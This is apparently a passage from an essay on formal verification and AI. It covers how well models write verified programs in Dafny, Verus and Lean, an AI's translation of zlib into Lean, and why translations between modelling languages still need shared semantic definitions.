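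An existing language has an advantage because AI models have examples to learn from. *Can we secure AI with formal methods?* describes a 2025 test in which standard models wrote verified programs 82 percent of the time in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. Later results in Lean, such as Claude Code's, are much higher, so the choice of language may matter less now, though a new language would still start with almost no examples.

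Agents could also weaken the case for a common language by translating between languages whenever two models have to be combined. Nobody seems to have defended this position at length in print, but there is some evidence for it. In another talk titled *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib from C to Lean. The AI also proved that, at every compression level, compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte with the Lean version returns the original.

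That theorem is about the Lean version. That version passed a test suite, which is evidence that it behaves like the C program, but weaker evidence than a proof. Translations of models can go wrong in ways that tests may miss. Suppose a broken pump is repaired at a constant rate of 0.1 a day, and an agent translates this into daily steps with a repair probability of 0.1. The correct probability is 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095, so the translated model slightly overstates the pump's reliability.

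Agents that can translate between modelling languages make a common notation less important. But to prove a translation correct, an agent needs the semantics of both languages in a single logic and a definition of what the translation must preserve. Agents therefore still need shared definitions of what models mean and when one model refines another. ARIA's reference definition is more valuable as a library of these definitions than as a new language for people to write in.
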